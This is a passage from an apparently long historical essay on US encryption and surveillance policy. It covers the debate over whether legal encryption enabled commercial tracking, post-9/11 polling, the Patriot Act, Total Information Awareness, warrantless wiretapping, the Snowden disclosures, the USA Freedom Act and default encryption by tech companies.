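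Finally, Bernstein disputes Whittaker's accusation that the campaigners saw "the government as the sole threat to fundamental rights". He quotes the programmer Eric Hughes, whose 1993 "Cypherpunk's Manifesto" warned people not to expect privacy from "governments, corporations, or other large, faceless organizations". In 1997 the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman published a story about a future in which a central office tracks what everybody reads and sells the profiles to retailers.

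These texts show that Whittaker's accusation is too broad. But the rest of Bernstein's evidence fits Rider's findings quite well. The 1995 brief in his lawsuit warned of "the government and others, including high-tech criminals", and the appeals panel that sided with him in 1999 mentioned government, criminals and neighbours, but neither passage mentions companies.

In 1993 Hughes did name corporations as a threat to privacy, but he did not want a legal limit on what they collected. He thought companies gained from talking about people, and that trying to stop them meant fighting "the realities of information". He wanted people to protect themselves with tools such as encryption.

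### BULLRUN as evidence

Whittaker's suspicion about the government's motives rests largely on BULLRUN, a secret NSA programme that Snowden's documents revealed. Following Rider, she says the NSA set it up in 2000, "as if on cue" after the export reversal, to get data through relationships with technology companies and to undermine encryption where those companies would not help. She also mentions an allegation that the NSA paid RSA $10 million to put a vulnerability into its software.

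Bernstein disputes the date. He thinks it comes from a 2010 presentation by GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, which described the NSA's efforts over "the past decade" to break widely used internet encryption such as SSL. The presentation describes an attack on particular technologies, and the NSA had been attacking encryption for much longer. In 1970 it and the CIA secretly bought Crypto AG, a company that sold encryption equipment, and sabotaged its products. Companies had also cooperated with the NSA before. Under Project Shamrock, telegraph companies gave it copies of millions of telegrams, although lawyers at three of them had advised against it.

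Bernstein has the stronger argument on this point. Cooperation between companies and the NSA needed neither the internet nor legal encryption, so cooperation after 2000 does not show that a bargain was struck in 1999. The GCHQ presentation also suggests that the agencies had not accepted encryption, since it reported that they had been discarding "vast amounts of encrypted Internet data" until they found ways to exploit it. If company data had been an adequate substitute, they would have had less reason to spend a decade on codebreaking.

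Kuner, a lawyer who opposed key escrow in Germany in the 1990s, shares Whittaker's suspicion that governments changed strategy. He wrote after the Snowden disclosures that they "actually won the crypto wars", having realised that they could get massive access to data without a public debate. This is an inference from how things turned out. Officials may equally have lost the argument over escrow and then relied on the methods they still had, and nothing that Kuner or Whittaker cites shows which happened.

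### What survives of the argument

The evidence does not support the claim that legal encryption caused commercial surveillance. Before the government gave way on encryption, it had already chosen not to regulate tracking, and companies were already collecting data while the export controls on encryption were in force. Nobody has explained how longer encryption keys would have led companies to collect more.

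Whittaker's evidence does support a more modest claim, that the campaigners won the right to use strong encryption, companies' use of data stayed almost unregulated, and the campaigners' business allies then had no reason to go on fighting. A witness list for an encryption hearing in Reams (2000), *Law of E-SIGN*, includes Microsoft and the software company Citrix alongside the Center for Democracy and Technology and Human Rights Watch. Microsoft's witness, Ira Rubinstein, had told Congress in 1997 that industry could help law enforcement because it sold American products in such volume. Bernstein accepts that some companies both asked for freedom to sell encryption and offered to help the government with surveillance. He denies only that either activity depended on the other.

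The privacy groups had fought key escrow alongside Silicon Valley, but in the campaign over commercial tracking that Crain describes, they lacked its support and faced opposition from companies that hoped to profit from tracking. The groups were also divided. EPIC wanted government action, while the Center for Democracy and Technology worked on new forms of self-governance for the internet. Public concern was not enough to move Congress.

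No source in the dispute identifies anyone who offered the campaigners a data law in exchange for keeping export controls, so "trade" is still the wrong word. If they had refused to work with industry, they would probably have had weak encryption for longer and still no data law. The fair criticism is that some of them put too little effort into legal limits, and Hughes's manifesto suggests that some did not want any.

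Bernstein worries that Whittaker's version will discourage people from resisting government surveillance, because they may fear that doing so helps corporations. Whittaker explicitly rejects defeatism, and thinks it is pointless to scold individuals for using Gmail because they have little power over how companies build their systems. But her remedy, that the public should gain power over "how, and for whom" those systems work, is much vaguer than a bill.

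In Pluralistic's *The internet was made for privacy* (2025), the writer Cory Doctorow agrees with Whittaker that legal encryption set off the growth of the internet, but blames surveillance on the absence of privacy law. He argues that companies keep the ability to read their customers' data because no law stops them. He says Congress has not updated consumer privacy law since a 1988 act on video rentals. This overlooks a 1998 law on children's data, though that law left adults unprotected. He says Congress holds back because police and spies like having access to what companies collect. That would explain why officials have been slow to act, but not why voters have rarely punished them for it.

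Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, finds a related weakness in the case for encryption. Campaigners have usually argued that exceptional access would make everybody less secure, as the cryptographers did in their 1997 paper on key recovery. Some cryptographers are now trying to design "lawful-surveillance protocols", which would let governments read encrypted data without weakening the system as a whole. If they succeed, the security argument will give little reason to oppose exceptional access. People who object to the government reading their messages, however safely it does so, will need an argument based on privacy.

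## Surveillance powers and opinion after September 11, 2001–2012

On 13 September 2001, two days after the September 11 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire called for a worldwide ban on encryption products without a backdoor for governments. Companies had been free to export strong encryption for less than two years. That day and the next, a firm polled 1,001 American adults about encryption for Newsweek.

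The journalist Declan McCullagh (2001) published the wording and results of a poll question on encryption in *Clarification and exact wording of encryption poll question*. The pollster told people that their phone calls and emails were "often encrypted to protect privacy and confidentiality", then asked whether they would favour "reducing encryption of communications" to help the FBI and CIA watch people suspected of terrorism, even at some cost to privacy and to business. 54% would favour it, 39% would not and 7% did not know. In the same poll, 72% thought that reducing encryption would be very or somewhat helpful in preventing similar attacks (McCullagh, 2001, *Majority of Americans want anti-encryption laws, poll says*).

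The Newsweek poll does not show that the public had changed sides since 1994, when 80% opposed the Clipper chip, because the two polls covered different things. Clipper was a specific device to which the government would hold the keys. The Newsweek question mentioned terrorists but not keys, and "reducing encryption" could have meant shorter keys, fewer users or a spare key for the FBI. The question did include the drawbacks for privacy and business, so it was not simply slanted towards a yes. One reader of McCullagh's mailing list, a former survey researcher, doubted that a random sample of the public understood encryption well enough for the answers to mean much.

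Repeated poll questions are a better guide to how fast opinion moved. Pew had long asked whether the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, 49% said yes, but by March 1996 only 30% did. In September 2001 the figure was 55%, according to Pew Research Center's *American Psyche Reeling From Terror Attacks*.

People could expect to lose some liberty without wanting to. In that same survey, 70% opposed letting the government monitor personal phone calls and emails. An ABC News/Washington Post poll, in PollingReport's *War on Terrorism*, found 92% in favour of laws that would make it easier to investigate suspected terrorists, and 71% still in favour if that meant giving up some liberty and privacy. Many people probably pictured somebody else as the target. A Los Angeles Times question that opened with the need to fight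 terrorism divided respondents more evenly, with 50% approving of giving agencies authority to "read all private e-mails" and 45% disapproving.

### Why Congress left encryption alone

Gregg began drafting a bill that, according to Fisher (2001) in *Escrow*, would have made key escrow compulsory. In mid-October a spokesman said Gregg had "no intention" of introducing it (McCullagh, 2001, *Sen. Gregg changes his mind, won't introduce anti-encryption bill*). CCIA (2001), a computer industry association that had written to Gregg opposing the plan, welcomed the news.

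It is hard to tell how much the letter mattered. The Taipei Times (2001) reported that opponents repeated the arguments of the 1990s, that strong encryption software without a backdoor was already available worldwide and that backdoors would make systems vulnerable. Banks and online shops now relied on encryption and stood to lose it. The Bush administration left encryption out of the powers it asked Congress for. The 54% majority for weakening encryption therefore did not change policy, just as a two-thirds majority for private phone calls had failed to stop CALEA in 1994.

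### What the Patriot Act changed

The USA PATRIOT Act became law on 26 October 2001. The House had passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, according to the roll-call database Voteview. The administration had sent Congress a list of powers it wanted. The companies that had fought key escrow had little reason to fight this bill, because it did not make their products harder to sell and it protected them from lawsuits for helping with intelligence wiretaps.

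Many of its changes concerned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which set up a secret court to approve surveillance of spies and agents of foreign powers.

| Power | Before | Under the Patriot Act |
|---|---|---|
| Business records (section 215) | With a FISA order, the FBI could get records from a few kinds of firm, such as hotels and car-rental companies, if facts linked the customer to a foreign power | The FBI could seek "any tangible things" from anyone, for an authorised terrorism or spying investigation |
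| National security letters, which the FBI issues without a judge | The FBI needed facts linking the customer to a foreign power | The records only had to be relevant to such an investigation |
| FISA wiretaps | Intelligence had to be "the purpose" | Intelligence had to be "a significant purpose", so prosecutors could be more involved |
| Roving FISA wiretaps (section 206) | Each order covered a particular phone or company | One order could follow a target who kept changing phones |
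| Police collection of metadata as calls happen | The law described telephones | The law also covered email and internet use |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, the act's temporary sections mostly let investigators move faster, with fewer approvals and against more kinds of target. House majority leader Dick Armey, a Republican, and Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, had insisted that 16 sections expire after four years unless Congress renewed them.

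The Patriot Act's expiry dates gave opponents some leverage. Senators of both parties blocked a renewal in December 2005, and Congress added some safeguards before passing it in March 2006. But the renewal made 14 of the 16 expiring sections permanent, leaving expiry dates on only the sections covering business records and roving wiretaps. The expiry dates had never covered the act's changes to national security letters, which attracted little controversy in 2001. Audits that Congress ordered in 2006 found that the FBI had seriously misused the letters. The FBI had also improperly obtained phone records more than 700 times with "exigent letters", as the Senate Judiciary Committee recounted in *The USA PATRIOT Act Sunset Extension Act of 2011* (2011).

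Voters were not pressing hard for repeal. In a December 2005 Gallup poll, reported in *Americans Protective of Civil Rights* (Moore, 2005), half the sample was asked about the Patriot Act: 34% thought it went too far in restricting civil liberties, 44% thought it was about right and 18% wanted it to go further. In the other half, 65% thought the government should not violate basic liberties to fight terrorism. Many people evidently held that principle without believing that the act broke it, and Gallup's description of the act mentioned only people "suspected of having ties with terrorists". Opinion was no more hostile in Pew Research Center's *Public Remains Divided Over the Patriot Act* (2011), where 42% called the act a necessary tool and 34% a threat to civil liberties, compared with 39% and 38% in 2006. Few respondents could have known that the NSA was by then using section 215 to collect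 the phone records of millions of Americans.

### Total Information Awareness

Opponents of surveillance won one large fight in these years, over a system called Total Information Awareness (TIA). In November 2002 the New York Times reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing it. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal under President Reagan, ran the project. EPIC's *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)* describes the plan as a "virtual, centralized, grand database" of financial, medical, travel and communication records, which software would search for patterns that might reveal a planned attack. DARPA also funded research on recognising people at a distance by their faces or the way they walked.

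Because terrorists are rare, the method can flag far more innocent people than terrorists, even with a low error rate. Suppose 3,000 terrorists live among 300 million people, and a program flags 99% of the terrorists and one in every thousand innocent people. It would flag 2,970 terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people, so roughly 99 in every 100 suspects would be innocent. David Jensen, who did research for the programme, acknowledged that "high numbers of false positives can result" (Sniffen, 2004, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*).

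The opposition included people who rarely agreed. William Safire, a conservative columnist who had worked for Richard Nixon, warned readers that every purchase, prescription and email would go into the database. EFF, EPIC, the American Conservative Union and Americans for Tax Reform all signed a January 2003 letter to Congress, which the ACLU published as *Coalition Letter to Key Members of Congress*. Computer scientists questioned whether the system could work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended it as the way of "putting the pieces of the terrorism puzzle together" that Congress and the public had been demanding.

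In February 2003 Congress made further funding for the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness programme conditional on a privacy report and restricted the system's use on Americans. The Pentagon renamed it "Terrorism Information Awareness" in May. In July the Senate voted unanimously to block its funding, despite lobbying by the administration. That summer the press learned that DARPA planned a website where people could bet on terrorist strikes, and Poindexter, whose office ran the programme, resigned in August. Senator Ron Wyden, who led the campaign in the Senate, told Government Executive that the betting site had given him another reason to keep going (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003). In September Congress closed Poindexter's office and ended the programme's funding.

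TIA's critics had several advantages that opponents of the Patriot Act lacked. The program was unclassified and had a sinister name and a leader many people distrusted. It was still research, so no agency could claim that the program had caught anybody. It also needed new money each year, which let Wyden attach conditions to spending bills that Congress had to pass. Public opinion therefore mattered less than it would have for a separate bill.

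The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, ended the funding but exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, which a classified annex described, so some of the work continued. Agencies could deploy these tools only in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

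In National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), Shane Harris traced two of the main parts of Total Information Awareness (TIA) to a research office at NSA headquarters. He reported that the prototype that tied the tools together had become "Basketball", and that Genoa II, software to help analysts anticipate attacks, had become "Topsail". Some contracts stayed the same, but the new office may have scaled back or dropped the prototype's privacy protections. Basketball was funded until at least September 2004. Topsail won a $3.7 million contract in October 2005, but by early 2006 the government was cancelling it for lack of funds.

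Harris found no document showing that anyone had used these tools to spy on Americans, and Poindexter's former deputy denied that their research had involved such spying. When Wyden asked about the transfers at a Senate hearing, General Michael Hayden, the NSA's former director, offered to answer in closed session. The evidence suggests that the research survived Congress's vote, but not that the grand database did. Congress's ban on domestic use may have held, but secrecy kept outsiders from checking.

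### How warrantless wiretapping became legal

While Poindexter was giving speeches about TIA, the NSA was running a secret programme, which nobody could campaign against because the public did not know about it. From October 2001, on President Bush's orders, the agency intercepted international calls and emails of people in the United States whom it suspected of links to terrorists, without the court orders that FISA required. The New York Times revealed this on 16 December 2005, the day senators blocked the Patriot Act renewal.

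Pew asked whether it was generally right or wrong to monitor "Americans suspected of having terrorist ties" without a court's permission. Between early 2006 and early 2009, support ranged from 48% to 54%, according to Pew Research Center's *Balancing Act*, with Republicans much more supportive than Democrats. In 2011, only 29% favoured government monitoring of "personal telephone calls and emails" to curb terrorism. That question could cover anyone's calls, not only a suspect's.

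In January 2007 the administration put the programme under the FISA court. After a judge on that court limited what the NSA could collect, the administration asked Congress for a new law. The Protect America Act of August 2007 allowed surveillance of people believed to be abroad without individual court orders, but it expired the following February. Congress then passed the FISA Amendments Act, by 293 votes to 129 in the House and 69 to 28 in the Senate, and Bush signed it on 10 July 2008.

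The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 contains Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Under Bush's programme, the NSA could target people inside the United States without a court order. The act required one, and also required one to target Americans abroad, which FISA had not. But agencies could still collect Americans' calls and messages with foreign targets, and this made much of the earlier practice lawful. The act also gave legal immunity to phone companies that had helped the NSA, which ended dozens of lawsuits against them. Privacy groups had fought the Clipper chip with computer companies on their side, but now they faced phone companies that wanted protection from their own customers' lawsuits.

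### Civil liberties against security in the polls

Gallup and Pew each repeated a question about terrorism and civil liberties through the decade. Gallup asked people whether the government should take all necessary steps against terrorism, even if these violated their basic liberties, or only steps that did not. Pew asked people whether they worried more that the government's policies on terrorism did not go far enough to protect the country or that they went too far in restricting liberties.

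| Date | Pollster | Security first | Liberties first |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2002 | Gallup | 47% | 49% |
| September 2002 | Gallup | 33% | 62% |
| December 2005 | Gallup | 31% | 65% |
| August 2011 | Gallup | 25% | 71% |
| July 2004 | Pew | 49% | 29% |
| October 2005 | Pew | 48% | 34% |
| February 2006 | Pew | 50% | 33% |
| November 2009 | Pew | 40% | 36% |
| January 2010 | Pew | 58% | 27% |
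| October 2010 | Pew | 47% | 32% |

Large majorities favored liberty when Gallup asked, and steady pluralities or majorities favored security when Pew asked. A person could consistently give both answers, because Gallup asked about a principle and specified that liberties would be violated, while Pew asked about the policies in force, which most people did not think had affected them. The 2011 figures come from Gallup's *Americans Still Say Liberties Should Trump Anti-Terrorism* and USA Today (2011).

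Opinion reacted more to threats than to news of surveillance. In Pew's series, answers barely changed between October 2005 and February 2006, although Americans had learned in between that the NSA was wiretapping people without warrants. On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger tried and failed to blow up an airliner over Detroit. Pew Research Center's *Obama Image Unscathed By Terrorism Controversy* (2010) reported that the share who wanted more protection was 18 points higher in January 2010 than in November 2009. By October 2010 it had fallen by 11 points. Support for security also fell quickly after September 11. Gallup's figure dropped 14 points between January and September 2002, but Congress had already passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks.

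Congress kept extending the remaining powers when they were due to expire. In March 2011, a Justice Department official told a House hearing that one of them, a 2004 "lone wolf" provision for watching foreigners with no known link to a terrorist group, had never been used. That spring the Senate Judiciary Committee proposed renewing the powers with more audits and stronger privacy rules, which the administration had endorsed, but in May Congress passed a four-year extension without these changes. The attorney general had already adopted several of the committee's safeguards as internal policy, which a successor could drop without asking Congress.

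In Pew's 2012 survey of political values, 64% of Americans were concerned that the government was collecting too much information about people like them, and 74% had the same concern about business. That December, Congress renewed the FISA Amendments Act for five years, after the Senate voted down every amendment that would have added oversight.

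## The Snowden disclosures and the limits that followed, 2013–2015

Five months after Congress renewed the FISA Amendments Act, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had copied from the NSA. The first, on 5 June 2013, was a secret order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the agency daily records of its customers' calls. Stories the next day described PRISM, through which the NSA got emails and other data from Google, Facebook and other internet companies under Section 702. In September the press revealed BULLRUN, the agency's programme to weaken or get round encryption. In October the press reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad.

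Internet companies started encrypting the traffic on their cables almost at once. Congress took two years to restrict the phone-records programme and left the other surveillance programmes mostly unchanged.

### How every phone call became "relevant"

The Justice Department explained the phone-records programme in a July 2013 letter to Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, the Patriot Act's main author (Congressional Record, *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2014*, 2013). Phone companies handed over the numbers dialled and the date, time and length of each call, but not names or what anyone said. The NSA stored all these records and let analysts search only for numbers they reasonably suspected were linked to particular foreign terrorist groups. In 2012 fewer than 300 numbers or other identifiers met that test.

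Section 215 let the FBI demand records only if they were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The Justice Department accepted that most of the phone records had nothing to do with terrorism, but argued that the whole collection was relevant because the important records were somewhere inside it. It said the search tools needed all the records because nobody could tell in advance which calls would matter, the phone companies might delete their records, and a suspect's calls could cross several networks. Sensenbrenner thought this argument made a "mockery" of the standard in the Patriot Act.

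Officials relied on limits on searching the data, while their critics wanted limits on collecting it. Representative Joe Barton said the issue was not how careful the NSA's staff were but "whether they have the right to collect the data in the first place". The limits on searching were also looser than they seemed. The Stanford researchers estimated that a two-hop search from one phone reached about 25,000 people, so searches from 300 starting points could have reached as many as 7.5 million people if none overlapped.

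### What Americans said about it

Pew Research Center and the Washington Post polled 1,004 adults on 6–9 June 2013, while the first stories were coming out. Pew's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* (2013) reports that 56% called it acceptable for the NSA to use "secret court orders" to follow the phone records of "MILLIONS of Americans" when investigating terrorism, and 41% called it unacceptable. The question mentioned courts and terrorism, and both tend to raise support. In the same survey, 52% opposed letting the government monitor "everyone's email and other online activities", even if officials thought this might prevent attacks, and 45% supported it.

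Only 27% of respondents were following the phone-records story very closely, compared with 33% in 2006, when the press reported much the same thing about the Bush administration.

From mid-June 2013, the Pew Research Center asked people whether they approved of the government collecting phone and internet data to fight terrorism. It published the first three results in *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013), *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013) and *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014).

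| Date | Adults polled | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–16 June 2013 | 1,512 | 48% | 47% |
| 17–21 July 2013 | 1,480 | 50% | 44% |
| 15–19 January 2014 | 1,504 | 40% | 53% |

In spring 2014, 42% approved of the programme and 54% disapproved, so the shift against it had lasted at least some months. The shift was not a response to President Obama's speech of 17 January 2014, in which he cut the permitted searches from three hops to two and asked the FISA court to approve each search term. Approval was the same in interviews on the two nights before the speech and the three nights after it, and half the sample had heard nothing about his changes.

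The July 2013 survey also asked about the government's anti-terrorism policies in general, and 47% worried more that they had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, while 35% worried more that they had not gone far enough to protect the country. This was the first time that worry about liberties had led since Pew began asking in 2004, and it was 15 points higher than in October 2010. By January 2015, 49% again worried more about protection and 37% about liberties, according to Pew Research Center (2015). The militant group Islamic State had seized much of Iraq and Syria in the meantime, which probably accounts for some of the change.

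The people most worried about civil liberties were not the ones following the news most closely. Adults under 30 put civil liberties ahead of protection by 60% to 29% in July, but only 12% had followed the phone-records news very closely in June. They were also almost evenly divided on the programme.

### How the parties changed places

In January 2006, under President Bush, a poll by ABC News and the Washington Post found that 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats considered the NSA's warrantless wiretapping acceptable. In June 2013, under President Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats considered the phone-records programme acceptable.

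Interviewers asked different questions in 2006 and 2013. In 2006 they described the NSA listening to calls and reading emails of people "suspected of involvement with terrorism" without a court's approval. In 2013 they described court orders covering the call records of millions. Whoever was president, someone who cared mainly about court approval could have rejected the 2006 surveillance and accepted that of 2013, while someone who cared mainly about the surveillance of innocent people could have done the reverse.

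Two other comparisons in Pew's June 2013 surveys help to separate wording from party loyalty.

| Question | Republicans, earlier | Republicans, 2013 | Democrats, earlier | Democrats, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA programme is acceptable (2006, different wording) | 75% | 52% | 37% | 64% |
| Would feel their privacy violated if the government had their data (2006, similar wording) | 28% | 68% | 77% | 53% |
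| Government should be able to monitor everyone's email (2002, same wording) | 53% | 45% | 41% | 53% |

The privacy question asked about phone records in 2006 and phone or internet data in 2013, but both versions asked people how they would feel about the government having their own data. Republicans' answers shifted by 40 points. The email question was worded identically both times, and the parties swapped positions on it too, though the changes were smaller. The Republicans' 8-point fall on that question is within the margin of error for the 165 Republicans Pew asked. Wording probably explains some of the reversal, but many people also appear to have judged surveillance partly by who was running it.

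The gap between the parties on the NSA's programmes narrowed from 38 points in 2006 to 12 in 2013. *Partisanship in Everything* (2013), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, attributes the mild disagreement to support for the programme from leaders of both parties.

### Approval among people who thought they were being watched

If people tolerate surveillance because they assume it happens to somebody else, those who think it has happened to them should oppose it. Pew's July 2013 survey allows a rough test. Although officials insisted that the government was collecting only metadata, 63% of respondents believed it was also collecting what people said or wrote, and 27% believed it had listened to their own calls or read their own emails. Of that 27%, 58% disapproved of the data collection, but 40% still approved.

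About 400 respondents believed that the government had read their own messages, so the 40% approval among them could be off by roughly six points either way. Since 50% of the whole sample approved, approval among everyone else must have been about 54%, or about 14 points higher. That gap may overstate the effect of the belief, because people who already distrust the government are more likely both to suspect it of reading their mail and to disapprove.

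Opinions about the courts divided people far more sharply. Among those who thought federal courts adequately limited the collection, 75% approved, compared with 36% of those who did not. The cause could also run in either direction here, since people who like a programme have a reason to believe that somebody is supervising it.

Some evidence suggests that information lowers support. FCW's *When Americans approve of government surveillance* (2015) reported from a later Pew survey that "the more people learn, the more their confidence in surveillance efforts wanes". In that survey, 87% of adults had heard of the programmes, and 61% of those had become less confident that the programmes served the public interest. But these people were describing changes in their own views, and people can lose confidence in a programme without wanting a law against it. The fall in approval between July 2013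 and January 2014, as new disclosures kept appearing, is better evidence. It suggests that sustained news coverage can change the views of perhaps one person in ten.

### The House vote of July 2013

On 24 July 2013 two Michigan representatives, the Republican Justin Amash and the Democrat John Conyers, proposed an amendment to the annual defence spending bill. It would have barred the NSA from spending money on any section 215 order that was not limited to records about a person under investigation. Senator Wyden had also used a funding ban against Total Information Awareness ten years earlier, but phone-records collection was already running and had defenders who credited it with saving lives.

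Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told members that the phone programme and another programme had stopped terrorist plots 54 times. Tom Cotton compared the amendment to a leaf blower that would blow away the whole haystack in which analysts looked for needles. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

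Just before voting on Amash's proposal, the House approved another amendment, from Mike Pompeo, by 409 votes to 12. It forbade the NSA to target Americans under Section 702 or to store the content of their communications under Section 215. The first was already illegal and the administration already prohibited the second, so the amendment changed nothing about bulk phone records. Representative Zoe Lofgren called it "a fig leaf". However they voted on Amash's proposal, members could now tell voters that they had backed privacy.

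The Amash amendment lost by 217 votes to 205, after what Cassata (2013), in *Unbowed, foes of NSA spying program vow to fight on*, described as furious lobbying. John Boehner and Nancy Pelosi, the two parties' leaders in the House, voted against it. Republicans opposed it by 134 to 94 and Democrats supported it by 111 to 83, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2013). The newspaper also quoted a campaigner saying that seven more votes would have ended bulk collection, but the Senate would still have had to agree.

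Pew Research Center thought that the close House vote mirrored divided public opinion. It did overall, but most House members in each party voted against the view more common among their party's voters. Democratic voters approved of the data collection by 57% to 36%, but most House Democrats voted to restrict it. More Republican voters disapproved than approved, yet most House Republicans voted to keep it.

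Strong feeling among voters explains part of the Republican vote. Cassata reported that libertarian-leaning conservatives, supporters of the anti-government Tea Party movement and liberal Democrats had led the revolt. In Pew's June survey, 65% of Tea Party Republicans disapproved of the surveillance, and 75% had heard "a lot" about it, against 42% of other Republicans. A Republican whose most active voters were in the Tea Party had good reason to support Amash. Voter feeling explains less of the liberal Democratic revolt, because liberal Democrats in the survey were also paying attention but approved of the programme by 52% to 45%, while their representatives opposed it.

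The Federation of American Scientists' *Fractured Consensus Seen in House Vote on Surveillance* expressed doubt that any intelligence programme could last long with 49% of the House against it, but the NSA's bulk collection of phone records continued for another 28 months after the vote.

### How the USA Freedom Act passed

In 2014 the administration itself proposed ending the NSA's bulk collection. A bill to do so, the USA Freedom Act, fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate that November. Its supporters had more success the next year, even though worry about terrorism was higher, because section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015.

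The expiry date came from the bargain that Armey and Leahy had struck in 2001. If Congress did nothing, section 215 would revert to its wording of 25 October 2001, according to the House Judiciary Committee's page *USA Freedom Act* (2015), and the FBI could again demand records only from a few kinds of business. For most of the previous 20 years, people who wanted limits on surveillance had needed Congress to act, but now the defenders of surveillance needed it to.

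On 7 May a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, though it did not order the NSA to stop. Within a week the House passed the bill by 338 votes to 88. The Senate missed the deadline, so the powers lapsed. It passed the bill by 67 to 32 on 2 June, and Obama signed it the same day. C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* (2015), a column for librarians, reported that the compromise had the support of many civil liberties groups, congressional "surveillance hawks", the intelligence agencies and the administration.

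EFF had withdrawn its support after the court's ruling, hoping that Congress would strengthen the bill, but it celebrated the first real restrictions on the NSA to pass both houses in more than 30 years. In the ACLU's *Senate Passes USA Freedom Act*, its lawyer Jameel Jaffer said the vote indicated that Americans would no longer give the agencies "a blank check". The 2014 polls on the phone programme fit that reading, but Pew's January 2015 poll does not. The deadline, the court's ruling and the agencies' consent more convincingly explain why the bill passed when it did.

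### What the act ended and what it left

The central change in the *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015* was to require a "specific selection term" in every section 215 order. The term had to identify a person, account, address or device, or something similarly specific, and limit the records sought as far as reasonably practicable. A whole phone company, state, city, zip code or area code did not qualify by itself.

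Phone companies now kept the call records. To get them, the NSA had to persuade the FISA court that there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" linking a number to international terrorism. The company would then produce that number's call records each day for up to 180 days, along with the records of the numbers it had been in contact with. If a suspect had called 100 people and each of them had called 100 others, one order could reveal up to 10,000 numbers. In 2017 the NSA collected more than 534 million call records, including duplicates, from orders on 40 targets.

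Officials did not regard the new system as a loss. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote in *Implementation of the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015* (2015) that "the overall volume of call detail records subject to query" would be greater than before. The companies evidently held records that had never reached the NSA's database. The act limited what the agency held about everybody but may have improved what it could find out about a suspect's contacts.

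| Power | After the act |
|---|---|
| Bulk collection of phone records under section 215 | Ended on 28 November 2015 |
| Other business records under section 215 | Continued, with a specific selection term |
| National security letters, and FISA orders for metadata as calls happen | Continued, but not for bulk collection |
| Roving FISA wiretaps and the "lone wolf" provision | Restored after lapsing, until 2019 |
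| Section 702, the basis of PRISM | Almost unchanged |
| Executive Order 12333, the presidential order behind most NSA spying abroad | Unchanged |

The act also let the FISA court appoint outside advisers and required the government to publish the court's important rulings, at least in summary. In *USA FREEDOM Act Reinstates Expired USA PATRIOT Act Provisions* (2015), the Congressional Research Service expected the first ruling on a selection term to be among those published. Publication addressed a problem that polls from the Bush years had exposed, since the public could not object to an interpretation of section 215 that only a secret court and a few officials had seen.

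### What the companies did in the meantime

Google had begun encrypting the links between its data centres before the disclosures and sped up the work in 2013. Yahoo promised in November 2013 to do the same and finished by the end of March 2014. In January 2014 it also made HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, the default for its email service, four years after Gmail. Anyone tapping those connections would then collect scrambled data.

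Encryption of email between providers spread more slowly, because both providers had to support it. Google reported that 33% of the messages Gmail received from other providers arrived over an encrypted connection in December 2013, and 61% in October 2015. Over the same period, the share of messages from Gmail to other providers sent over an encrypted connection rose from 60% to 80%.

Most websites were smaller and had less money. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a file that lets browsers check that they have reached the genuine site. Certificates usually cost money and took some skill to install. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit project whose founders included EFF and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, began issuing them to the public free and automatically. At that point, fewer than 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. The share reached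 about half in early 2017 and about 80% in early 2020.

Snowden deserves only part of the credit for the spread of web encryption. Gmail's switch to default encryption and the planning for Let's Encrypt both came before June 2013, and browser makers later pushed sites to switch by marking unencrypted pages as insecure. But the disclosures gave Google and Yahoo a new commercial reason to hurry, because they had customers around the world. In most of the countries Pew surveyed in 2014, majorities opposed American monitoring of their citizens. Representative Jared Polis had warned the House during the Amash debate that the NSA's programmes threatened trade and American jobs, much as software companies had warned about Clipper.

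A new default at Yahoo protected everyone who used its email, including people who approved of the NSA, without requiring them to do anything. By contrast, in Pew Research Center's 2015 summary, only 22% of adults had changed how they used technology at least "somewhat" because of the disclosures.

The technical and legal responses addressed mostly different kinds of surveillance. Encrypting cables did not protect phone records, because a phone company has to know who is calling whom to connect the call. It did not stop PRISM either, since Google and Yahoo could still read what was on their servers and had to hand it over under Section 702. The Freedom Act did not restrict the tapping of cables abroad. So by the end of 2015 Americans had a legal limit on the collection of their phone records and a technical defence against some interception, but neither protected the emails that the companies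 kept.

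## Encryption by default and the campaigns against it, 2014–2026

In September 2014 Apple went further than Google and Yahoo, which had encrypted the traffic on their cables, by making itself unable to unlock its customers' phones. Its new iPhone software, iOS 8, encrypted most of a phone's contents with a key that depended on the owner's passcode, and Apple kept no copy of either. Until then, police with a warrant could send Apple a locked phone and the company would extract photos and messages from it. Google announced the same default for new Android phones, and in 2016 WhatsApp switched to end-to-end encryption, which protected messages in transit between phones.

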